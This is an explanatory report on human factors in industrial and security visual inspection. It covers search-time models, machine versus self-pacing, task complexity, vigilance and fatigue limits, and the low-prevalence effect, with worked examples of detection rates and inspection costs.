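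Dirt gives inspectors more to examine. One assembly operator made 63 fixations in 18 seconds on a dirty blade and 35 in 11 seconds on the same blade after cleaning. But one defect stood out more against the dirt, and 11 participants did worse on that blade when it was clean, while eight did better. An assembly operator who had found the defect on the dirty blade missed it on the clean blade after looking at it for less than a fifth of a second.

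Participants who took longer were no more accurate, but comparing slow people with fast people doesn't test the search law, which describes what happens when the same person spends more time on the same item. Participants chose their own time, and they probably looked longer at blades they found difficult or when they were unsure of themselves. Finding out how accuracy changes when a line sets the pace would need evidence from working inspectors.

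Eye tracking also has practical limits. The researchers excluded four of the original 54 participants because the tracker couldn't follow their eyes well enough. The defects were too small for the software to count automatically how often people looked at them, so the researchers examined the eye-movement plots themselves. For most plants, it makes sense to point out missed defects first and use eye tracking only if the cause is still unclear.

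### Where the search law goes wrong

The random-search law assumes that inspectors don't remember where they have looked. Ghylin and colleagues say it usually fits inspection data well, but not everyone searches at random. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), 60 students inspected items at their own pace, and their stopping points closely matched a model of systematic search.

One sign of a systematic search is that passing a good item takes about twice as long as finding a defect, because a defect turns up halfway through the scan on average. In Ghylin and colleagues' study of 416 screeners, those without special training took 10.0 seconds to pass a harmless bag and 9.1 seconds to detect a bomb. Those with the training took 8.4 and 5.7 seconds. Both ratios are well below two, but the researchers point out that recognition and response times add to both figures and so lower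 the ratio, which means it isn't a reliable test by itself.

A systematic inspector finds defects sooner than the random law predicts, as long as the scan covers everything. If a fixed scan path leaves a gap, random search is better for finding defects in that gap. For example, an inspector who never turns a casting over will miss every defect underneath, however long they spend on the top. The Federal Aviation Administration's review of earlier research reports that people who handled objects while inspecting them settled into fixed scan paths and made errors by sticking to them.

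A single value of τ can also be misleading. Suppose half of a plant's defects are easy to find, with a τ of 5 seconds, and half are hard, with a τ of 40 seconds. In 20 seconds, inspectors find 98 percent of the easy ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, or 69 percent overall. Doubling the time to 40 seconds raises the total to 82 percent. A single τ fitted to the 69 percent would give a prediction of 90 percent, which is too high because almost all the defects still unfound after 20 seconds are hard ones. The plant should therefore estimate τ separately for each important type of defect.

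An item with several defects is easier to reject but harder to inspect completely. If a casting has two defects, each with a τ of 10 seconds, an inspector who searches for the full 20 seconds has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one but only a 75 percent chance of finding both. Inspectors who stop at the first defect never find the other. Aust and colleagues watched an inspector find the larger of two defects on a blade and move on, while an engineer kept looking and found the smaller one too. Medical researchers call this "satisfaction of search". The missed defect matters mainly when the plant repairs parts instead of scrapping them.

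Inspectors can also stop before finding anything, especially when defects are rare, and a calculation from their average time then overstates how many defects they detect. Suppose inspectors average 20 seconds per casting but spend 10 seconds on half of them and 30 on the rest. With a τ of 10 seconds and 92 percent correct judgement, they detect 73 percent of the defects, not the 80 percent calculated from the average. The extra time on some castings doesn't make up for the hurried search of the others, so anyone using the law should record how long inspectors spend on each item.

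## Setting pace, task complexity and shift length

Whoever designs an inspection job decides whether it is machine-paced or self-paced, how many kinds of defect one person looks for, and how long that person works before a break. In machine-paced inspection, the line moves on after a fixed time, whether or not the inspector has finished. In self-paced inspection, the inspector moves on when ready. Records of how long inspectors spend on each item don't show how long they should spend or who should decide.

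### Machine-paced or self-paced

In a 1975 experiment by McFarling and Heimstra, people inspected 255 slides of printed circuits. Half the people worked at a machine's pace for 52 minutes, or about 12 seconds per slide. The others set their own pace but were told to try to finish in the same time. Schlegel and Beneke (1986) report in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* that the self-paced group detected more defects and found the task less uncomfortable.

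The self-paced people may have done better only because they slowed down. Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, tested this by pairing people who were looking for defects in electrical schematics. One person in each pair could press a button to delay the next circuit. The other saw the same circuits for the same length of time but had no button. According to Schlegel and Beneke, the person with the button still did better. Feeling in control may have helped, or the extra time may have come when the person with the button needed it but not always when the partner did.

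Schlegel and Beneke compared the two kinds of pacing in an experiment with 12 psychology students. The students looked at computer displays of a cross made of the letter I. Half the displays were defective, with the cross off-centre, one arm too long or a T in place of an I. Six students saw each display for a fixed time and then answered, while the other six answered as soon as they had decided.

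| | Machine-paced, half a second | Machine-paced, one second | Self-paced, speed stressed | Self-paced, accuracy stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of flaw | 88% correct | 95% | 96% in 0.76 seconds | 96% in 0.93 seconds |
| Three types of flaw | 83% correct | 86% | 90% in 1.04 seconds | 94% in 1.68 seconds |

With one type of flaw, students who set their own pace did about as well as machine-paced students who had a full second to look. With three types, the self-paced students did better, and they took well over a second when asked to be accurate. There was no significant difference between self-paced students and machine-paced students who had one second, but with six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real one. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts, so they don't separate misses from false rejections.

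Some people can stay accurate under a range of time limits. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance*, 12 people learned to sort a simulated product into four quality categories, then worked under six conditions with pacing that varied in speed and rigidity. Their accuracy held up, but their heart-rate variability, which the researchers used as an index of mental effort, changed. People who work harder to keep up may be able to do so for the length of an experiment but not for a whole shift.

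Self-pacing helps only if inspectors spend the extra time on the right items. Suppose half of a plant's castings are simple, with a mean search time of 5 seconds, and half are complicated, with a mean of 15. Under the random-search law, inspectors who give every casting 20 seconds find 86 percent of the defects. If they spend 14 seconds on the simple castings and 26 on the complicated ones, they find 88 percent. If they do the reverse, perhaps because the complicated castings are tedious, they find only 80 percent.

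Schlegel and Beneke recommend self-pacing wherever production allows it. If the line can't stop, letting a few items queue in front of the inspector can still provide some of the benefit, because the inspector can take longer over one item and catch up on the next. But a self-paced job with a demanding hourly quota is close to a machine-paced one.

### Choosing a time per item

If the line has to set the pace, Schlegel and Beneke advise first studying each inspection task to find out how much time inspectors need to reach the desired accuracy. Drury's earlier paper, *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), covers seven studies and describes a method for finding the most economical speed. The relation between speed and accuracy was similar whatever the product, and theoretical models partly explained it. The time needed can still differ between products, so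 a plant needs its own measurements.

The plant can have inspectors judge a set of test items whose condition is known, then repeat the test with a different fixed time per item and a new random order each round. It then puts a price on misses, false rejections and inspectors' time. The table uses invented results for 1,000 items, 2 percent of them defective. A miss costs $100, a false rejection $5 and a second of inspection one cent.

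| Time per item | Detection | False rejection | Cost of misses | Cost of false rejections | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 42% | 2% | $1,160 | $98 | $50 | $1,308 |
| 10 seconds | 62% | 3% | $760 | $147 | $100 | $1,007 |
| 20 seconds | 80% | 4% | $400 | $196 | $200 | $796 |
| 30 seconds | 86% | 5% | $280 | $245 | $300 | $825 |
| 40 seconds | 88% | 6% | $240 | $294 | $400 | $934 |

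The cheapest time is 20 seconds, but 30 seconds costs only $29 more, while 10 seconds costs $211 more. The plant should therefore allow too much time rather than too little when it is unsure, as it usually will be, because with 120 defective items in a test set it can't reliably tell a detection rate of 80 percent from one of 86. If a miss cost $200, 30 seconds would be the cheapest.

The time per item also determines how many inspectors the plant needs. If an inspector spends 20 seconds looking at each item and 5 seconds handling it, they inspect 144 items an hour, so a line that makes 1,000 an hour needs seven inspectors working continuously. If each inspects for only 50 minutes in the hour, the line needs nine.

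These figures apply to the equipment and methods in use during the test. Inspectors who are asked to hurry at the same task usually make more mistakes, but better lighting might improve both their speed and their accuracy. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* uses this distinction to explain why measures that improve quality can also increase output.

### Parts, defect types and standards

An item can be complex because it has many parts, because it can have many kinds of defect, or because each kind of defect has its own standard. These sources of complexity need different remedies.

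An item with more parts takes longer to inspect because there are more places to search. The inspector is also more likely to reject it when it is good. Suppose an inspector wrongly flags one sound solder joint in 1,000. That inspector would reject 5 percent of good circuit boards with 50 joints and 39 percent of those with 500, despite judging each joint equally well. Comparing inspectors' false rejection rates per board would therefore make those who work on large boards look far too strict.

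Gallwey and Drury studied the other two kinds of complexity in *Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986). They varied whether people looked for two, four or six types of fault, and whether all types had the same standard or each had its own. The number of fault types had a large effect on search, and having different standards mostly affected judgement. Restricting faults to certain areas of the item made no difference, even though a smaller area should be quicker to search.

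The participants were 18 industrial quality-control workers and 48 students, and the two groups didn't differ significantly. This makes experiments on students somewhat more credible as a guide to factory work, at least for a simulated task that is new to everyone. The result is weaker evidence about inspectors who have handled one product for years.

Gallwey and Drury's results suggest that inspectors who have to look for six fault types need more time or fewer types, and that those who have to remember six standards need to have the standards within reach. According to See, a nuclear weapons parts plant in Kansas City already follows the recommended practice of giving inspectors standards for direct comparison. An inspector who has a sample part with a barely acceptable scratch can compare a doubtful scratch with it instead of relying on memory to judge whether the scratch is too deep.

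### Looking for one type of defect at a time

See's list also includes searching for one defect at a time "for optimal performance". Schlegel and Beneke describe experiments by Geyer and colleagues in which looking for any of three flaws consistently took two seconds longer than looking for one. In Schlegel and Beneke's own experiment, which used similar displays, the self-paced students took 1.36 seconds with three types of flaw and 0.84 with one. But a plant that looks for one type at a time would have to search three times to find all three.

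Searching separately for each of the three types of flaw, at 0.84 seconds per search, takes 2.5 seconds, nearly twice as long as one search for everything. The inspector also has three chances to reject a good item. The self-paced students were 96 percent correct when they looked for one type of flaw. If they erred equally often on good and defective displays, and their errors in different searches were independent, three searches would accept only 88 percent of good displays (0.96³) and detect about 96 percent of defective ones. On a set that is half defective, they would be 92 percent correct, the same as when they looked for all three types at once.

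On the same assumptions, searching separately halves the misses, from 8 to 4 percent, but raises false rejections from 8 to 12 percent. That is worthwhile for a nuclear weapons part but probably not for packaging. Much of the benefit may come from the extra time. When asked to be accurate, the students who looked for all three types together scored 94 percent in 1.68 seconds, and nobody tested how well they would have scored with 2.5 seconds.

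Separate searches make the most sense when the defects require different ways of looking. Swirling a vial to make particles move, for example, is a poor way to look for a crack in its neck. Schlegel and Beneke suggest putting more than one inspector at a station that looks for several kinds of flaw, but they didn't test this.

### The vigilance decrement

When people watch for infrequent events, they detect fewer of them as time goes on. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is the usual argument for limiting how long anyone inspects without a break.

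The research started with Mackworth's 1948 study of Royal Air Force radar operators, which Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) summarise in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*. The operators watched a hand move around a clock-like dial and reported its occasional jumps. They became more likely to miss jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and their performance kept falling until about half an hour in, then levelled off. Short breaks restored it. The operators also missed more jumps when one came soon after another, or when they also had to listen for a telephone message.

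Later studies measured people's ability to detect a signal separately from how strict they are about reporting one. Typically, people become less able to detect a signal over time (d′ falls) and less willing to report one (the criterion rises).

In 1995, See, Howe, Warm and Dember combined 42 vigilance studies in a meta-analysis. How much d′ fell depended on whether people could compare two things in front of them or had to compare what they saw with something they remembered. It also depended on how quickly events came. A faster rate generally made the decrement worse, but not for every kind of task:

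| | Sensory task, such as comparing the lengths of lines | Cognitive task, such as checking letters or numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both things are in view | Faster events reduce the decrement | Faster events increase the decrement |
| The person compares from memory | Faster events increase the decrement | Faster events reduce the decrement slightly |

Judging scratches against a remembered standard is a sensory task that relies on memory, so on these results a faster line should make the decrement worse. If inspectors could compare each scratch with a reference sample on the bench, a faster line should make the decrement smaller. Applying these laboratory results to factory work is a large extrapolation, though, because no signal in the 42 studies lasted longer than 1.5 seconds.

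### Whether it happens in real inspection

The clock hand's jump lasts only a moment, so an operator who looks away misses it, but an inspector holding a vial can look again. Speed and colleagues make the same point about airport screeners, who can stop or reverse the belt if their attention slips. They doubt that vigilance research is the right model for X-ray screening.

Experiments with screeners support the doubt. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had screeners inspect simulated X-ray images of cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked without breaks. Performance didn't fall in either group. The breaks reduced distress but didn't affect performance.

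Buser and colleagues also found that ordinary d′ was a less valid measure of the screeners' performance than a version with a slope of about 0.6, which allows for unequal spread in the evidence. That slope implies that the evidence varied about 1.7 times as much for bags with threats as for harmless ones, so researchers who rely on d′ could mistake a shift in criterion for a loss of ability.

*Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, which describes an experiment of the same design, reports that the screeners' response tendency changed at the beginning of the task, while their inspection performance held for the full hour. A plant that compared only the first ten minutes with the last ten might mistake this early change for fatigue.

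Studies of longer inspection sessions have had mixed results. In the four-hour X-ray study by Ghylin and colleagues, detections and false alarms both fell by the last hour. Speed and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which people looking for noxious weeds from the air got significantly worse over several hours. They also cite Spencer and Schurman (1995), who found no change in detection over four hours of self-paced eddy-current inspection. In US airport screening, some studies found that performance fell, others that it rose, and the rest that it stayed level.

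One reason may be that inspectors rarely work without interruption. Speed and colleagues quote a 1985 review by Craig, who noted that inspectors often inspect continuously for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, even when the job lasts much longer. In between, they do other tasks, such as fetching parts or filling in forms. Screeners ask colleagues for advice and wait for passengers to collect their bags. An employer who removes these interruptions to increase output may create the uninterrupted watch that Mackworth studied.

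See and colleagues warn that automation may make vigilance effects more pronounced, because the person stops actively inspecting and only monitors a machine that finds the defects.

### Where the time limits come from

Limits on continuous inspection differ by a factor of six, mostly because little evidence lies behind any of them.

| Limit | Where it applies | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Screening of passenger baggage in the European Union | Precaution, without clear empirical evidence, according to Buser and colleagues |
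| 30 minutes | X-ray screening at US airport checkpoints | Unclear, according to Speed and colleagues, though people often cite vigilance research |
| 2 hours | Continuous visual inspection in general | A 2002 work by Bainbridge, which See and colleagues cite for preventing vigilance effects |

The half-hour limit matches the point where Mackworth's operators stopped getting worse. But if inspectors behaved like those operators, 30 minutes would be too long, because most of the decline would already have happened. The two-hour limit is hard to justify by the same research, because performance on vigilance tasks often starts to drop within 10 to 15 minutes. The two-hour limit makes more sense as a limit on general tiredness.

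Speed and colleagues designed a large experiment to find the right time limit for US screeners. About 240 screeners at six airports would each examine X-ray images for two hours without a break, and the researchers would score them in five-minute blocks. Each screener would spend 10 seconds on an image, and about one bag in ten would contain a threat, so each would see roughly three threats in a block. That is too few to show whether one screener is getting worse, but the whole group would see about 720 threats per block.

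A plant would have the same difficulty. If 2 percent of vials are defective and each vial takes 10 seconds to inspect, an inspector sees fewer than four defective vials in half an hour. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 80 to 70 percent, the plant needs about 290 defective vials from each of the two periods it compares. It would have to pool about 80 half-hours from each period or add defective vials itself.

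Until a plant has such data, changing tasks every 20 to 30 minutes is a reasonable precaution where it costs little. It is expensive at US checkpoints, where screeners spend 30 minutes on the X-ray and about an hour away from it, so each machine needs three qualified people. An hour on and an hour off would require only two, and Buser and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that detection would be worse.

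### Fatigue, night work and breaks

Unlike the vigilance decrement, fatigue from long hours and lost sleep builds up over a shift or several shifts in a row, and a ten-minute break won't cure it.

In 2013, a review of ultrasonic recordings from the Shearon Harris nuclear plant found a 0.26-inch sign of a flaw that analysts had missed the year before (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021, *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*). Investigators thought fatigue from long working hours might have contributed, but they also mentioned noise, distraction and cramped quarters, and the flaw was hard to detect anyway. Because this miss had so many possible causes, it is weak evidence about any one of them.

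For night work, Sanquist and Harrison rely mainly on research into how doctors read medical images. They conclude that fatigue grows with time on the job, particularly at night, when the work conflicts with the body's daily rhythm. They recommend breaks during long, monotonous tasks and, if crews have to change shifts, rotating them forward, from days to afternoons to nights.

Inspectors should also finish the item they are working on before taking a break, and colleagues should save their questions until then. Sanquist and Harrison report that doctors interrupted while reading an image tend to spend less time on it when they return, and that more discrepancies follow. One ultrasonic examiner they interviewed always restarts a data set after an interruption.

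Inspectors can spend a break on other work. See's list includes such "working breaks" as a way to avoid vigilance effects. Switching from one X-ray screen to another probably wouldn't help much, but switching to packing or paperwork might. Even if breaks don't improve detection, the lower distress that Buser and colleagues measured is a good reason to keep them.

### How these faults show in the record

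To tell these problems apart, a plant needs to record every verdict on items whose condition is already known, along with the time spent, the type of defect, the line speed and the time since the last break.

| Fault | When misses are most common | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | On large items and faint defects, and when the line runs fast | Inspection times bunch up at the limit, and misses fall when inspectors get twice as long |
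| Too many types of defect | On certain types, even in items with few parts | Inspectors reject the defect once someone points it out |
| Too many standards | On borderline defects | Inspectors still judge the defect wrongly when someone points it out, and reject acceptable marks |
| Vigilance decrement | Late in a spell of unbroken inspection | Detection recovers after a short break |
| Fatigue | Late in a shift, or after several nights | A short break helps little |

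Comparisons between shifts can mislead because the night shift may have different products, newer staff or a faster line. The fairest comparison tests the same inspectors on the same items at different hours. Airports can collect such data during normal work because their X-ray systems can add stored images of threats to the scans of a small share of real bags.

The number of rejects is nearly useless for this purpose. If the vial inspector's detection rate fell from 80 to 70 percent during a shift, the share of vials rejected would fall only from 6.5 to 6.3 percent. If the inspector instead caught as many defective vials as before but wrongly rejected 4 percent of good ones rather than 5, the share rejected would fall further, to 5.5 percent. A supervisor who tracked only rejects would miss the drop in detection and mistake the improvement for a problem.

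## Inspecting when defects are rare

Inspectors tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. Psychologists call the defect rate "prevalence" and this pattern the low-prevalence effect. It differs from the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection that develops as someone keeps watch. Prevalence is very low in breast cancer screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have the disease.

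### Rare targets in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, somewhat like X-rays of baggage. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, about 16 percent when one in ten did, and about 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

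The researchers also mixed common, rarer and very rare targets. People missed about 11 percent of the common ones, 25 percent of the rarer ones and 52 percent of the very rare ones. Unless the rare targets were also harder to see, people must have been less ready to notice or report them. General haste or boredom can't easily explain the difference, because people didn't know in advance which target a picture contained, so hurrying should have made them miss common and rare targets alike.

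### What happens to escapes

Suppose a plant improves its process and its defect rate falls from 10 to 1 percent. Suppose also that its inspectors miss defects at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, and that nobody checks the products after them.

| Defect rate | Defective items in 10,000 | Miss rate | Defects caught | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 840 | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 |

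Customers get about a fifth as many defects as before, not a tenth. A planner who assumed that the miss rate would stay at 16 percent would expect 16 escapes, about half the real number. If the plant had tested its inspectors on a set that was half defective, the planner would assume a miss rate of 7 percent and expect only 7 escapes.

The low-prevalence effect can't cancel out a tenfold improvement in production, though. Even if the inspectors caught nothing, 100 defects would escape, which is still fewer than 160.

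Finding each defect by inspection takes much longer when defects are rare. At ten seconds per item, the inspectors catch a defect every two minutes when the defect rate is 10 percent and every 24 minutes when it is 1 percent.

### Ultra-rare defects

Some targets are even rarer in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches from the game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found these 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

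Some of this gap may exist because players have had little chance to learn what a very rare item looks like. But inspectors have the same problem with a defect that turns up once a year.

A type of defect can be ultra-rare even if a plant's overall defect rate isn't especially low. If 2 percent of items are defective and the defects are split equally among 15 types, each type appears in 0.13 percent of items. Similarly, about 0.5 percent of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05 percent show architectural distortion, one sign of possible cancer.

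### Specialists reading medical images

The low-prevalence effect also occurs in specialists doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together, so half of the cases they saw showed cancer.

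The radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the normal workload than in the later review. The comparison is unusually strong because both settings included the same cancers, but the later review was probably also more like a test, which may have made the radiologists more careful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for miss rates of up to 30 percent in radiology. In 2011, Evans and colleagues reported the low-prevalence effect among specialists who read cervical smears.

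Some studies of medical images have found no such effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss more of the rare targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A large radiology experiment by Gur and colleagues in 2003 also found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large effect overall, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. An employer therefore shouldn't count on experience to protect inspectors from the effect.

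### Factory studies

Industrial researchers were studying the problem decades before Wolfe and colleagues. Harris published a paper on defect rate and inspection accuracy in 1968, and Fox and Haslegrave published one in 1969. In 1973, *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* already referred to the "usual drop" in fault detection as incoming quality improves.

That study found the same drop at the glassworks, where, according to Embrey, inspectors were checking colour television tubes. The data came from real production, which makes them more relevant to factories than a laboratory search for tools. But nobody controlled the defect rate, so when it changed, the mix of faults or the customers' demands could have changed too.

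If the inspectors had kept outgoing quality perfectly constant, as Drury and Addison thought they were trying to do, improvements in production would have brought customers no benefit at all. Let p be the defect rate and q the share of defective items that the inspectors let themselves pass on. Leaving false rejections aside, the detection rate they need is

D = (p − q) / [p(1 − q)].

For a q of 0.4 percent, this gives:

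| Defect rate | Detection rate needed | Defective share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.4% |

Real inspectors can't hit such a target exactly, because they don't know how many defects they have missed. But if their manager judges them only by outgoing quality, they have little reason to reject more items once quality reaches the usual level. One warning sign is that outgoing quality stays the same after production clearly improves.

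### Why people miss rare defects

The leading explanation, according to Caruso and colleagues, is that people change two thresholds when targets are rare. They need more evidence before they call something a target (a stricter criterion), and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found anything. In Drury's two-stage model of inspection, the first change affects the decision stage and the second affects the search stage.

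In the pooled results, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when 1 to 30 percent of displays contained a target than when about half did, while d′ didn't change significantly. People seem to have become less willing to report a target when targets were rare, although a shorter search can also raise the criterion score. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. In addition, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

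Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed a third cause. People who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row may press the "no" key before they can stop themselves, even though they have seen the target. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for tools among photographs of other objects and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

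| Share of displays with a tool | Misses by people who couldn't correct | Misses by the others, before correction | Misses by the others, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people who could correct their answers fixed more than half of their misses without being told they were wrong. Response times were also consistent with hasty key presses. People who couldn't correct their answers responded about 0.23 seconds faster before a miss than before a detection, and they slowed by 0.16 seconds right after a miss.

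The same people's false alarm rate fell from 0.70 percent when half of the displays had tools to 0.06 percent when 2 percent did. Their d′ works out at about 3.7 in both conditions, while c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. Many of them had probably recognised the tool and pressed the wrong key, but an analyst with only these figures would conclude that they had become more reluctant to report a tool.

But hasty key presses don't explain the whole effect. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues also tried giving people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have avoided the tickets by starting their search later rather than by searching longer.

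Fleck and Mitroff's claim to have eliminated the effect is also stronger than their data support. Even after correction, misses rose from 4 to 10 percent as tools became rarer. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The reason inspectors miss rare defects probably depends on the task. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds on average to answer. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty responses explain radiologists' misses. An undo button is an easy precaution on a fast sorting line but would probably do little for someone who spends ten seconds turning each vial.

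Researchers still disagree about the other causes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the explanation when people search moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that wandering attention was the main cause of misses (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

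Some of the change may be sensible, because rarer defects call for a higher criterion (c) and a shorter search if the consequences of each outcome stay the same. Under the standard formula, with a d′ of 3.7, c should rise by about 1.04 when the share of targets falls from 50 to 2 percent. Fleck and Mitroff's participants raised theirs by 0.78.

To keep the same detection rate as defects become rarer, inspectors therefore have to spend more time, and reject more good items, for every defect they catch. That may be right for a safety-critical part, but the plant has to allow for it in its quotas and scrap targets.

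### How feedback alters the effect

Immediate feedback seems to make people miss rare targets more often. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a T among Ls when either 80 percent or 20 percent of displays contained a T. In the first experiment, 106 people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets were less common, they missed more of them and decided faster that there was no target.

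In the second experiment, 98 people did the same task without feedback. Their miss rate and search times didn't reliably change when targets became less common, but they made more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one. Similarly, other researchers had found that when people sorted single items into categories, they widened their idea of what belonged in a category as examples of it became rarer.

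In Caruso and colleagues' pooled results, the criterion also shifted about one standard deviation more when people got feedback after every answer, although this estimate is very imprecise. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms a correct "no", which teaches people to expect another "no". They describe the same pattern in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, where experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became stricter at low prevalence only when they got feedback.

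The effect doesn't require feedback, though. Fleck and Mitroff gave people no feedback but told them beforehand how common tools would be. Among people who couldn't correct their answers, the miss rate was still three times as high when tools were rare. The effect may depend on people knowing that targets are rare, which they can also learn from feedback.

Most factory inspectors don't learn immediately whether each verdict was correct, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in real work. But an inspector who has worked for years on a line with few defects knows that they are rare, even without that feedback.

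These findings don't mean that plants should stop giving inspectors feedback. The glass inspectors missed fewer faults once they got faster feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable effect from feedback given once per block of trials, but all six comparisons behind that result came from a single publication.

### Making defects seem less rare

The best-supported remedy is to show inspectors more defects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. Only one worked. It added short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, to a long session with rare targets and no feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also made more false alarms.

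Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this remedy against a more spread-out version. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10 percent of them. The students also did a second block with 50 extra displays, which came with feedback. About half of the students saw the extra displays together, halfway through the block, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw the extra displays scattered through the block, and all of those displays contained a T.

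Both methods raised detection of the real targets, with no significant difference between them. False alarms stayed below about 2 percent, so this experiment doesn't confirm that extra targets lead to more false alarms. But few people will mistake an L for a T, so extra targets may still increase false alarms in tasks with more ambiguous objects.

In later experiments where students had to look for either a T or an O, the extra displays helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that students directed their search towards items that resembled that letter. They didn't inspect more items overall or lower their criterion for reporting a target. The last experiment suggested that the extra displays worked mainly by making the target seem more common, not through the feedback.

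If the same is true of factory inspectors, adding cracked vials to the line won't help them much in finding particles. The inserted items have to cover every type of defect that matters, including the ultra-rare ones.

Inserting this many defects is also a lot of work. Becker and colleagues added one extra display for every five real ones. A plant that copied the scattered method would add 2,000 known defects to every 10,000 items. Inspecting the added defects would take up a sixth of the inspectors' time. If 1 percent of the real items were defective, the inspectors would then see defects in 17.5 percent of all items. Inserting fewer defects would take less work but would probably help less. Evans and colleagues' 50 inserted cancers were too few to make cancer seem common, and the radiologists missed many of them.

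A short session may be more practical. Fifty test items at ten seconds each take just over eight minutes, and the known defects stay away from the production line. Caruso and colleagues report that the change in criterion after such bursts carried over into the next block of rare targets. Nobody has established how long it would last on a factory shift, so a plant would have to score its inspectors at different times after the session to find out.

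Airports already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds stored images of threats to X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners immediately when they find one. Screeners whose monthly scores are too low have to take extra training. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues suggest that the added threats might also directly improve detection of real ones.

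But inserted targets aren't necessarily the best use of the money. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases into breast screening didn't improve detection over having two people read each image. Inserted cases could still help someone who works alone.

Another approach is to mislead people about their mistakes. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people found more rare targets after the researchers falsely told them that some of their correct "no" answers were misses. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit. But exaggerated feedback about misses can make people too ready to report a target, as it did with cancer in a mammography task. Deceiving inspectors is also a poor long-term policy, because they are likely to find out and then distrust accurate feedback too. Adding known defects to the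 work can make defects seem more common without false feedback.

### Changing how people search

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. The table gives the results that Becker and colleagues list in their review of earlier experiments.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing half of the items at a time | The low-prevalence effect remained |
| Making people wait before they could answer | The effect remained |
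| Showing people which areas they hadn't looked at | People didn't search more thoroughly, and the effect remained |
| Filming people while they searched | People found more targets overall, but the effect remained |
| Asking which item looked most like the target | The effect disappeared |
| Asking the same, then asking whether that item was a target | The effect returned |

"The effect remained" means that people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. A remedy can still be useful even if the effect remains. For example, filming inspectors may be worthwhile if it reduces misses at every defect rate and the inspectors accept the camera. The evidence on waiting is more mixed than the table suggests, because Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

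When researchers asked people to pick the most target-like item, they often picked the target if there was one, even when targets were rare. But they also had to pick something when there was no target. On a line where 1 percent of items are defective, inspectors using this method would flag a mark on all 9,900 good items in every 10,000. When researchers then asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target, they went back to missing rare targets.

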